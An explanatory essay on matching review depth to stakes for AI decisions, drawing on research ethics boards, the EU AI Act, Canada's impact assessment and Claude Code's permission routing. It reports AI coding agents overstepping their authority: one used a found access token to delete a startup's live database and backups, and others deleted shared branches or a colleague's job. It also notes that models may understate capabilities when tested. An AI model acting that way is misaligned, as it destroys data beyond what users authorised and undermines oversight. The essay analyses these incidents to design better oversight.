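# Tiered review of consequential AI decisions: matching scrutiny to stakes

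## Tiered review and why research ethics boards are a test of it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or moving money. It may read a settings file, which is usually harmless, and a moment later delete a database that a business depends on. Tiered review lets routine cases through with a light check or none, and holds serious cases for a heavier check, usually by a person. Tiered review can also apply to AI systems that make decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. A consequential AI decision is any action or ruling by an AI system that can cause serious loss or harm to a person or organisation. Research ethics boards, the committees that review studies on people before the studies start, have sorted their cases into tiers for decades, so their record is an obvious place to look for how such schemes go wrong.

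The deletion happened in April 2026, when a coding agent wiped the production (live) database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. In the founder's account, reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the cloud provider removed the data and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave the account of the provider, Railway. The agent had found an access token, a stored credential, on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion while trying to fix something unrelated. Railway's programming interface carried out the order at once, whereas a person who deleted the same data through its dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's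 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). It also extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

A tiered scheme has three steps. Someone sets the tiers by defining the classes of case and how deep a review each class gets. A person or program then assigns each case to a tier, and a reviewer examines the case itself. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices but requires a person's approval above $10,000. The limit may be too high, which is a fault in the tiers. The agent may pay a $12,000 invoice in two halves, so that it goes through without the required approval. This is under-assignment, the placing of a case in a lighter tier than the rules require. (Over-assignment is the reverse.) Or the payment may reach the right person, who approves it without reading. More careful reviewers would fix only the last of these. At Railway the fault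 lay in the tiers rather than in assignment or review, because the programming interface ran every request that carried a valid token, whether it restarted a service or destroyed a database.

### Review of systems and review of actions

System-level review checks whether an AI system is fit for a given job before anyone uses it. It happens once per version or per use and can take weeks. Action-level review checks whether a single decision or action, such as a payment or a deletion, may go ahead while the system runs. It may have to finish in seconds. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its companion report on agents puts testing before deployment under one group of principles, and monitoring and human oversight in operation under another. Neither kind of review can replace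 the other, because a system that passed its tests can still take a bad step, and a person who approves steps one at a time can miss the harm they add up to.

Ethics review is closer to the system level. A board approves a study's written plan, called a protocol, and the researchers may then see hundreds of participants under one approval, returning mainly when they want to change the plan. The boards' experience therefore applies fairly directly to decisions to deploy an AI system, but only by analogy to the approval of an agent's individual steps, the focus of most current design work on agents.

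That work has already settled on graded oversight. Bengio and colleagues observe that with longer chains of action "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action", and call for human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They found several companies doing some version of this. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, has three levels of oversight. It asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to actively watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether. Amazon Web Services has two levels: a plain confirmation, and a "return of control" in which a person can change the details of the action or add context before it runs. Singapore's model framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour,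 and limits set by the user. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Bengio and colleagues also describe graduated autonomy, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals.

All of this is good evidence that graded oversight is now common practice, but weak evidence that the grading works, since most of it comes from developers and regulators describing their own designs. The same survey also reports that approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, is already straining the approval of single actions.

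### The three US tiers

In the United States, research ethics boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). They work under the Common Rule, the federal policy for research on people that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), excludes some activities, such as journalism and oral history, from its definition of research. Studies that do count as research fall into one of three tiers: exempt, expedited review or full-board review.

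A study is exempt if everything it does with people falls within one or more of eight listed categories. These include ordinary classroom research, surveys and interviews, harmless experiments such as having adults play an online game, some reuse of existing data, and taste tests of food. Most categories carry conditions. A survey of adults qualifies outright if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily trace them to a person, or if disclosure could not reasonably expose the respondents to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If the answers are traceable and disclosure could cause such harm, the survey can still be exempt, but only after a "limited IRB review" of how the researcher will protect privacy.

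The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS guidance recommends that institutions not let investigators decide alone, because of the conflict of interest. It does allow a checklist or web form of simple yes-or-no questions that would let a researcher file the answers and start the same day, provided the determinations are correct. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Review*, a 2003 chapter on minimal-risk research, cites a 1995 survey in which 33 percent of boards routinely accepted the investigator's own declaration and 67 percent made an independent determination.

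To qualify for expedited review, research must appear on a list that HHS publishes, and the reviewer must not find that it involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal under the HHS definition if the harm or discomfort that the researchers anticipate is no more probable and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition sets no numerical threshold for probability or severity, and it does not specify whose daily life is the baseline, so two careful reviewers could disagree. The exempt tier does not apply this test directly. The National Academies noted that the earlier version of the rule did not require exempt research to be of minimal risk, although the drafters had chosen categories of research that mostly met that standard.

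The board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can carry out an expedited review. These reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. If they doubt that a study should be approved, they must refer it to the full board. Sending a case from a lighter tier or an automated check to a heavier tier is called escalation. Operator's top level, by contrast, is a refusal without deliberation.

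Everything else goes to the full board, which has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve. A member with a conflicting interest in a study takes no part in its review except to supply information.

The chart that Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) gives its researchers, VCU's *IRB Review Level Comparison Chart*, gives an idea of the proportions.

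| At VCU, July 2018 | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One analyst | One analyst or reviewer | Committee of 5–9 |
| Share of active studies | About 40% | About 50% | About 10% |
| Time to first comments | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Changes the researcher must submit | Certain types only | All | All |
| Continuing review | No | Only if the board calls for it | Yes |

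Nine in ten active studies were in a tier that doesn't require a committee. First comments took as long in the lighter tiers as in the full-committee tier, so the lighter tiers mainly saved the committee's attention. That is also the official reason for having them. The National Academies argued that lighter procedures protect participants adequately in minimal-risk research and free scarce resources for riskier studies.

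The boundaries have moved, mostly toward lighter review. The earlier rule had six exempt categories, and the present one has eight. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a further revision to expand exemptions for certain low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and board oversight at the proposed-rule stage.

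### What may carry over, and four differences

Research ethics boards have three recurring problems. Boards place similar studies in different tiers. Applicants gradually come to design or describe their studies in ways that qualify for lighter review. Reviewers receive more work than they can do carefully.

Ethics boards have served as a model for AI before. *Governing AI-driven health research*, a 2021 article, noted that people were turning to IRBs as a familiar form of oversight for health research that uses AI, and recommended ways to adapt them. But those boards still review studies, and loan refusals and database commands are much less like a board's usual work. The claim that tiered review of AI will meet the same three problems is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It rests on features the two settings share: generally worded rules, a reviewed party that gains from lighter review,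 and reviewers with limited time. It would be wrong if, for example, people independently assigning AI cases to tiers agreed nearly all the time, or if reviewers caught as many planted errors at the end of a long queue as at the start. Four differences between the settings suggest that it will fail in places.

The plainest difference is the number of cases. VCU had about 2,000 active studies, about 200 of them at full-board level. If a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day and people reviewed the same tenth, the 10,000 reviews would occupy about 21 people full time at one minute each. Overload is therefore much harder to avoid with AI, and either the share going to people has to be far below a tenth or machines have to do most of the reviewing. But the larger number of cases also makes inconsistency easier to study. A board may see only a handful of studies of one kind in a year, while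 an operator of agents can collect thousands of near-identical cases and count how often they landed in different tiers.

AI actions also leave less time for review. An ethics applicant waits a week or two for first comments, and the study is on hold in the meantime. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. No person can step in at that speed, so action-level review is harder for AI unless the designer builds in a delay, as Railway does by holding deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay would not work for actions that must be quick, such as blocking an attack on a network. System-level review mostly avoids this problem, because a company can usually hold back a deployment for as long as a board holds back a study.

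Ethics boards learn little about whether their tiers were right. In 2003 the National Academies were still calling for basic data on the harms that participants in social and behavioural research actually suffered. When an AI agent breaks something, the operator often knows within hours and has a log of the steps, which should make it easier to correct the tiers, but first impressions can still mislead. Abdelwahab reports that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate disaster copies off-site. AI review largely loses the advantage of fast, visible feedback when it covers decisions about people. A lender's records don't distinguish wrongly refused loans from rightly refused ones, and an applicant may never learn of the mistake, so AI review of these decisions is probably no better placed than ethics review and may be worse.

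The last difference is that an AI system under review may itself adapt to the rules, whereas a study protocol cannot behave differently while the board is reading it. Investigators learn which words on a form lead to which tier, and the companies that build and deploy AI systems can do the same. Bengio and colleagues list as a research priority tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may therefore understate its harmful capabilities. At the action level, an agent can also reach a lighter check without trying to evade the heavier one. On Abdelwahab's account, the agent at Railway was pursuing a mistaken idea of its task and happened to use the one route that had no delay. On balance, this makes steering toward lighter tiers harder to prevent with AI. But designers, unlike ethics boards, can build the tier into the software, so that a deletion waits 48 hours no matter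 who orders it or how they describe it.

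## Deciding which decisions need more scrutiny

Someone has to judge that deletions are serious before a designer can hold them for 48 hours, as Railway does. Designers draw on six measures to make such judgements: how severe the harm could be, how likely an error is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, whether the person in charge authorised the act, and how new the situation is. Most real schemes use several of these because each one misses cases that another catches.

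### Six measures of stakes

Severity is the size of the harm if a decision turns out wrong. Most schemes start with severity, which separates a $12,000 payment from a $40 one. But severity usually depends more on an action's target than on its form. The same command can clear a test database or a live one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of how the company's coding agent gets permission to act, lists four causes of dangerous actions, including an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A scheme that bases severity on a command's name will miss this mistake.

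Likelihood is the chance that the decision is wrong. Sorting by likelihood sends reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong, which is efficient if all errors do about the same harm. But it misses rare disasters, and likelihood is probably the hardest of the six to know in advance. Asking the agent how sure it is won't settle the matter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the weaknesses of language models.

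Reversibility is a useful but incomplete measure of how much scrutiny a decision needs. If someone can undo a mistake, the check can come afterwards, when it takes less work and reviewers know more. But the measure misses harm done in the meantime. PocketOS apparently got all its data back and still had a 30-hour outage. Somebody also has to notice the mistake. A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal in minutes, but won't if the applicant never complains. And many irreversible acts are trivial, such as sending a routine email. Article 7 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets the criteria for adding uses to the law's high-risk list, closes one gap in the measure. Under that article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, whatever technical means exist to correct it.

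The number of people affected matters because small harms add up. If an agent wrongly raises a price by $3, each customer loses little, but 100,000 customers lose $300,000 in total. Ranking mistakes only by the number of people affected would place this one above wrongly refusing one person's disability benefit. The number is also hard to see from single actions, since a biased loan system refuses one applicant at a time. Article 7 partly addresses this by counting harm that falls disproportionately on a particular group as well as harm to many people.

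Unlike measures of potential damage, authorisation concerns whose decision the act was. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Neither act looks reckless from the agent's side. Checking authorisation catches this kind of overreach, but it misses harmful acts that the user did request. Authorisation is also difficult to judge. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, its automated checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as covering the act.

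Novelty, finally, is a sign of how little the operator knows about a case. When a case resembles nothing the operator has seen, past error rates are a poor guide, and a person should probably review it. But a familiar action can still be as dangerous as it was the first time, so there should be some other reason to think it safe before scrutiny is relaxed. Article 7, by contrast, treats harm that a use has already caused, or documented concerns about it, as grounds for listing the use as high-risk, and a new use has less of a record to support listing it.

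### When a review is worth its cost

A designer can combine most of these measures into two quantities, the probability *p* that a decision is wrong and the loss *L* if it is wrong and nobody stops it. *L* depends on severity and the number of people affected. It also depends on reversibility, because it includes only the loss that remains after people have undone what they can, plus the cost of undoing it. Novelty and doubtful authorisation mostly raise *p*.

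Without review, the average loss per case is *p* × *L*. A review that catches a share *c* of the errors saves *p* × *L* × *c* on average and costs some amount *R*. It is therefore worth doing when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*, or equivalently *p* × *L* > *R* / *c*.

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80 percent of errors. It is then worth its cost when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is above $25 (20 / 0.8). One company lets its agent pay invoices of up to $10,000 without review. If one invoice in 100 is wrong and the company loses the whole amount each time, review is worth its cost on every invoice above $2,500, so the limit is four times too high. If one in 400 is wrong, review breaks even at $10,000, so the limit is right.

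The threshold depends on how good the review is. If tired reviewers catch only 20 percent of errors, it rises from $25 to $100. Fewer payments then qualify for review, because each review prevents less harm, even though more harm gets through overall. The cost of a review should also include false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless payments, and each stop costs $500 in late fees and phone calls, that adds about $10 to the cost of every review and raises the original $25 threshold to $37.50.

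The same arithmetic sets the threshold for a heavier tier of review. Suppose a committee costs $200 per case and catches 95 percent of errors. It catches 15 percentage points more than the $20 reviewer for an extra $180, so it is worth convening only when the expected loss exceeds $1,200. Cases with an expected loss of up to $25 get no review, those between $25 and $1,200 get one reviewer, and those above $1,200 go to the committee.

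All of this requires a value for *p*, which nobody has in the worst cases. If an agent has handled *n* similar, independent cases without an error, its operator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to the $20 review.

| Loss if the decision is wrong | Review pays if errors are more common than | Error-free cases needed to show that they are rarer |
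|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 40 | 120 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million |

An operator may well have a record of 120 invoices handled without error, but it won't have a record of 1.2 million error-free deletions of live databases, and a new version of the model arguably restarts the count. Guessing the probability of an error doesn't help much either, because the guess determines whether review is worthwhile. If a $10 million loss has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected loss is $10, which doesn't justify a review. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $100, which easily justifies one.

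The rule has a second problem, which would remain even if *p* were known. It treats a certain loss of $100 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million as equally bad. A large insurer can accept this because its losses average out over many cases, but a small firm that would close after losing $10 million would have no later cases to offset the loss.

Designers therefore tend to drop *p* at the top of the scale and sort by severity or irreversibility alone. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides agent actions into "autonomous" ones that are low-risk and reversible, "notify" ones that go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and "approve" ones that wait for a person. An action needs approval if it is high-risk *or* irreversible, so an irreversible action needs approval however unlikely an error is.

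Requiring human review of every irreversible action is defensible, but taken literally it would send every outgoing email to a person. Limiting review to actions that are both irreversible and severe removes most of those cases. Often it is better to reduce the possible loss, *L*. A backup, a spending cap or a 48-hour delay can turn a possible catastrophe into an inconvenience. The operator can then return to the ordinary rule, because its records can provide evidence about losses of that size.

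Ethics boards didn't drop probability. Under the minimal-risk test each reviewer supplies *p* by judgement, which at least avoids false precision.

### Three ways of writing the tiers down

A tier scheme has to be written so that other people can apply it. It can take at least three established forms: a list of uses, a scored questionnaire, or rules about types of action.

#### A list of uses: the EU's Annex III

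The AI Act defines risk much as the expected-loss rule does, as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity" (quoted from Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*). Nobody has to calculate that combination for each system, because legislators have already decided which kinds of system are high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among them. The other two are migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

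Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Providers assess their own systems under the supervision of national authorities, and can document a case for exempting a system even if its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission published the non-binding draft for comment on 19 May 2026.

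The draft makes two further points that matter for agents, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. First, human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III system is high-risk, because the law requires oversight after a system has been classified. Second, several AI systems that make up a larger one count as a single system, which can include agents whose linked actions serve a common purpose.

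The list is quick to apply. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can find its product there in minutes. But the list has gaps. Only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights can put a use on it, so a purely commercial loss doesn't count. The PocketOS deletion appears to fall in none of the eight areas. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within those areas, and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

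The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 and the ones for regulated products to 2 August 2028. It left the Annex III list unchanged but narrowed the product route to high-risk status. A component used only for things like convenience or performance tuning no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also added to the Act's outright prohibitions. From 2 December 2026, these will cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with conditions for systems not intended for that purpose. The high-risk obligations have not yet applied to anyone, so there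 is no enforcement record to show how well the list sorts systems by risk.

#### A scored questionnaire: Canada's impact assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these decisions broadly, as those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The October 2025 version of the questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total. A system's score, as a percentage of that maximum, places it in one of four levels: Level I up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that. The level determines the safeguards. For example, Government of Canada guidance on peer review requires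 outside review of systems at Levels II to IV, with at least one expert for Levels II and III.

A questionnaire can cover far more than a list. This one covers a decision's effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long they last and whether they are reversible. A department completes it at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final result so outsiders can see the reasons for a rating.

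The weakness is that the scores are added together, so mild answers can dilute an extreme one. The 20 questions on impact carry at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions on data. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero on everything else would reach 31 percent, which is Level II, "moderate impact", though no real system would score like that. A designer could prevent this dilution with an override, so that a severe and irreversible effect on health, for example, sets a minimum level regardless of the total.

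Oddly, officials who don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes the system more likely to be placed in a lighter tier, even though unknown probabilities are a reason for more scrutiny. The second assessment, before launch, may correct some of this if officials have learned the answers by then.

Canada and the EU also disagree about whether safeguards should lower the tier. If a Canadian department gets at least 80 percent of a separate set of mitigation points, its risk score is cut by 15 percent, enough to take a system from 55 percent (Level III) to about 47 (Level II). Under the EU draft, human oversight brings no such reduction. The expected-loss rule supports Canada's approach in principle, because a safeguard that works does reduce *p* or *L*. But somebody has to establish that it works, which is a large part of what the heavier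 review is for, and a reduction applied before that review simply assumes it.

#### Rules on types of action: Claude Code

Both of those schemes sort whole systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs to sort individual steps, many of them in the course of one task. It normally shows the user a permission prompt, a request for approval, before it runs a command or changes a file. In its "auto mode", software routes each step in one of three ways:

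- Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do specific commands that the user has approved in advance.
- Changes to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control, which keeps earlier copies, lets the user inspect and undo them later.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the step. This includes general system commands, web requests, outside services and files elsewhere on the machine.

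Two of the three routes skip advance review, and the third goes through the classifier. The first route is trusted because reading is harmless, and the second because project edits are reversible. Anthropic had to tighten the first route because many users had given blanket approval to tools that can run any code, which would have kept the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. Auto mode suspends those approvals, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete.

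This routing doesn't assign numbers to *p* or *L*. The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or affect other people's work. The classifier then considers narrow exceptions, followed by what the user authorised. It is supposed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. It also has to judge a command by what it will do rather than how it looks, so a chain of joined commands counts as one action, and a script counts as whatever it would execute. By that standard, two halves of a $12,000 invoice in one chain would count as one payment.

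Action-based rules are fast and specific, and a program can enforce many of them without judgement. But they don't account for a project's purpose. An edit inside the project folder passes unchecked whether the project is a hobby website or software for dosing insulin. Annex III was written to capture that difference. A company that deploys agents probably needs both a use-based tier for the deployment and action-based tiers within it.

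#### Where an unforeseen case lands

The three forms also differ in how they treat a case that nobody anticipated. The EU lists the serious uses, so an unlisted use stays out of the high-risk tier until someone adds it. Claude Code's designers listed the safe actions, so an unlisted action goes to the classifier. US ethics boards work the same way, sending unlisted cases to the full committee by default.

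Giving unlisted cases stricter review by default is safer, but it creates more work. Claude Code can handle that work because a machine does the checking. The EU's law covers a whole economy, and if it treated every unlisted use as high-risk, a spelling corrector would need the same paperwork as a hiring system. For an agent with access to money or live data, though, unlisted actions should almost certainly get stricter review by default, because nobody can list every way to cause damage, while the harmless types of action are fairly few and can be listed.

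### The dispute over fixed categories

All three schemes assume that a case stays in its original category. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that agents make this assumption unsafe. The same language model may help with a short story and then with a diagnosis. Developers update and retrain systems after approval. Groups of agents can behave in ways that no classification of the individual agents would predict. The people around a system also change, as when loan officers or doctors gradually stop overruling a tool that was supposed to be advisory. The tool is then in effect making the decision, although nobody has reclassified it.

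Their alternative is to measure each system continuously on three dimensions: how much authority it has to decide, how independently it operates, and who is accountable when it fails. Regulators or operators would set thresholds on these dimensions and adjust them as evidence came in. Lenders already do something similar when they score borrowers on a continuous scale and change the cut-off for a loan as economic conditions change. A hospital could track how often clinicians override its diagnostic system and tighten oversight when the rate falls.

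These objections apply to some of the schemes above more than others. The objection that one model has many uses counts against classifying models, but Annex III classifies uses and Claude Code classifies actions. A deletion destroys the same data whichever version of the agent orders it. Canada addresses the objection about updates, at least on paper, by requiring a new assessment after a significant change to a system. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the critics some support. Its new list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems places "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". Those codes define which systems an outside assessor is competent to examine and don't set a system's tier, but the drafters evidently had no settled category for agents.

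The drift in human reliance is the most serious objection, because it can happen without any change to the system or its stated use. The EU's draft partly avoids this problem because having a human in the loop doesn't move a system to a lighter tier. A company that puts "advisory" tools in its lightest tier lacks that safeguard.

Fixed categories are much easier to apply and audit than moving thresholds. An auditor who has the list and the case can check whether the case was in the right tier. With moving thresholds, the auditor also needs to know how the operator measured "authority", which cut-off applied that day, and whether the measurement was any good. Engin and Hand acknowledge that validated measures of their dimensions don't exist yet and that categories which shift too often create confusion. They reply that firms could be certain of the process for changing thresholds, even if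 they couldn't be certain of staying in one class. That certainty is some help to a regulator or a large bank, but less to an engineer who has to decide today whether an agent may send a payment.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Engin and Hand call categories essential and suggest keeping the EU's tiers as a baseline, with continuous tracking inside them. More recent frameworks also keep fixed classes. Reid and colleagues offer a triage tool that sorts deployments by whether one organisation governs all the interacting agents, several do under agreed rules, or nobody does. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets levels of permitted autonomy according to risk, reversibility and an organisation's readiness, separately from what the agent is technically able to do. A more capable new version therefore gets no extra autonomy until someone grants it, which removes one way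 for a system to outgrow its category unnoticed.

Neither side has much data. Engin and Hand's paper is theoretical, and the case for fixed categories also rests mostly on reasoning. On present evidence, it is sensible to assign cases to fixed tiers and track a few easily measured signals that prompt someone to review the assignment. The override rate is a reasonable first choice, but it needs cautious interpretation because clinicians who never overrule a tool may have stopped checking it, or the tool may be right.

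## Assigning like cases to the same tier

Even with fixed tiers, a scheme is predictable only if similar cases go to the same tier. Medical studies run at many hospitals are a good test, because for decades each hospital's ethics board usually reviewed the same plan separately.

### One study, many boards

Green and colleagues (2006) designed an observational study to qualify for expedited review and wanted to run it at 43 medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it although it didn't qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky (quoted in Robertson 2012, *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*).

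The sites disagreed about more than the tier. Twenty-three of them required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Five wanted physicians to sign a health-privacy consent, though the researchers were not asking them for health information. Twelve sites requested changes that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and the team spent 4,680 hours of staff time on approvals, about 109 hours per site.

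Laura Petersen, a health services researcher at the same department, had a similar experience with a trial that her team wrote up in 2012. The trial tested whether bonuses lead doctors to follow high blood pressure guidelines more closely. As she told Relias Media in *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, her team sought approval at 17 sites, and 14 eventually gave it. All 14 judged the risk minimal, but only one used expedited review. Another board rejected the trial as too risky for patients, even though the doctors were the subjects and the guideline was a national one. The approvals took more than 27 months and cost nearly $170,000 in staff time. The process also left the trial with a larger share of academic and specialist hospitals, whereas Petersen had wanted results that would hold for community and rural ones.

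Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, had a much easier time getting approval. Their study asked nurses at 14 hospitals to record on pocket cards the operational failures they ran into at work. Twelve hospitals approved it by expedited review and two took it to a full board. One of the 12 had accepted the approval of the coordinating university's board, so 11 of the 13 independent reviews were expedited. Approval took about 14 working days from submission.

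The coordinating team had sent each hospital a protocol, a consent form and an application with the answers already filled in. Patel and colleagues attribute the similar results to these templates and to the nature of the study, which collected its reports anonymously and involved no contact with patients. One study can't separate the two explanations or show how the templates worked. The templates may have given every board the same facts, or the boards may have been following the coordinating university's board, which had already approved the original application by expedited review.

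The table adds a genetic study by McWilliams and colleagues (2003), also quoted by Robertson, in which 31 boards rated the risk anywhere from minimal to high. The last column gives the chance that two random boards or sites chose the same outcome.

| Study | Answers | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Rejected | Two at random agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 43 | 1 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 56% |
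| McWilliams and colleagues | 31 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 0 | 64% |
| Petersen's team | 15 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 74% |
| Patel and colleagues | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 72% |

Petersen's row assumes that the 13 approvals without expedited review came from full boards. Petersen's boards agreed with each other about as often as Patel's did, but they mostly chose the heavier tier for a study that nearly all of them considered minimal-risk. So a high rate of agreement is not evidence that the tier was right.

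These cases probably overstate the problem, because a team whose study passes 40 boards without trouble has little reason to write an article about it. Robertson remarks that the leading journal in each medical specialty seems to have published one of these accounts. But Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of empirical research on US boards also found that boards vary in how they apply the federal rules.

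### What counts as minimal risk

Much of the disagreement is about minimal risk, the threshold for expedited review. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, a telephone survey published in 2004 by Shah, Whittle and colleagues, shows how differently experienced people apply that threshold. The researchers asked 188 board chairs to rate the risk of research procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. Such ratings matter more for children than for adults, because a board cannot approve a study that offers a child no direct benefit if its risk is more than a "minor increase" over minimal.

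| Procedure | Minimal | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1-in-100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

(The rest answered "don't know".) Two chairs picked at random would have put the blood draw in the same category about 68 percent of the time, and the allergy test only about 31 percent of the time.

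Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile with the definition. Minimal risk includes the risks ordinarily encountered in routine physical tests, and an allergy skin test is one such test, yet 70 percent of chairs rated it above minimal. Shah and colleagues also estimate that a car trip across town in rush hour carries about the same 1-in-100,000 risk of death for a child as the drug study. Car trips are part of daily life, but 59 percent of chairs considered the drug study too risky to approve without a direct benefit.

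The ratings may have varied partly because some chairs had the wrong risk figures in mind, or none, especially for harms such as anxiety. Chairs may also have interpreted a "minor increase" differently, since the regulations don't define it, or pictured different children. Six percent rated a lumbar puncture without sedation as minimal risk for ill children who had already had many, against 2 percent for healthy children, so a few chairs were apparently measuring risk against the daily life of the particular child. Chairs aged 60 or over were also more likely than those under 50 to give several procedures the lowest rating, but the older group had only 36 chairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

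The survey is limited because the chairs answered alone and by telephone, while a real board can discuss a case and consult someone who knows the procedure. Discussion may remove some idiosyncratic answers, but it can't remove all of them, or the boards in the multi-hospital studies would have agreed more often. It also wouldn't help much with expedited review, where a single member may decide.

### Boards checked against the official charts

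*Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict all this. The federal office that oversees ethics boards publishes decision charts that use a series of questions to find the right tier for a study. Hall, Feske and colleagues applied the charts to 313 studies that boards had already approved. The charts gave the same tier as the board for 97.8 percent of the 140 full-board studies and 93.8 percent of the 113 expedited ones, but only 75 percent of the 60 exempt ones.

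Both sets of results can hold because Green's team compared boards with each other, while Hall and colleagues compared each board with a chart. The Common Rule permits but doesn't require expedited review for studies that qualify, so a board can still send a qualifying study to its full committee. By that standard, only one of Green's 43 sites, the one that exempted the study, put it in a forbidden tier. The other 42, or 98 percent, followed the rules, but two sites picked at random still disagreed 44 percent of the time.

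Agreement between boards also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that 90 of every 100 studies clearly belong in one tier, and that the rules allow either expedited or full review for the other 10, so each board effectively chooses at random. Every board would match the rules on all 100 studies, and any two boards would agree on about 95. But a researcher who submitted one of the 10 to many boards would find about half choosing each tier. Hall's sample was a range of approved studies, most of them presumably easy to place. Green, Petersen and McWilliams each had a single study, which became worth writing about because boards found it hard.

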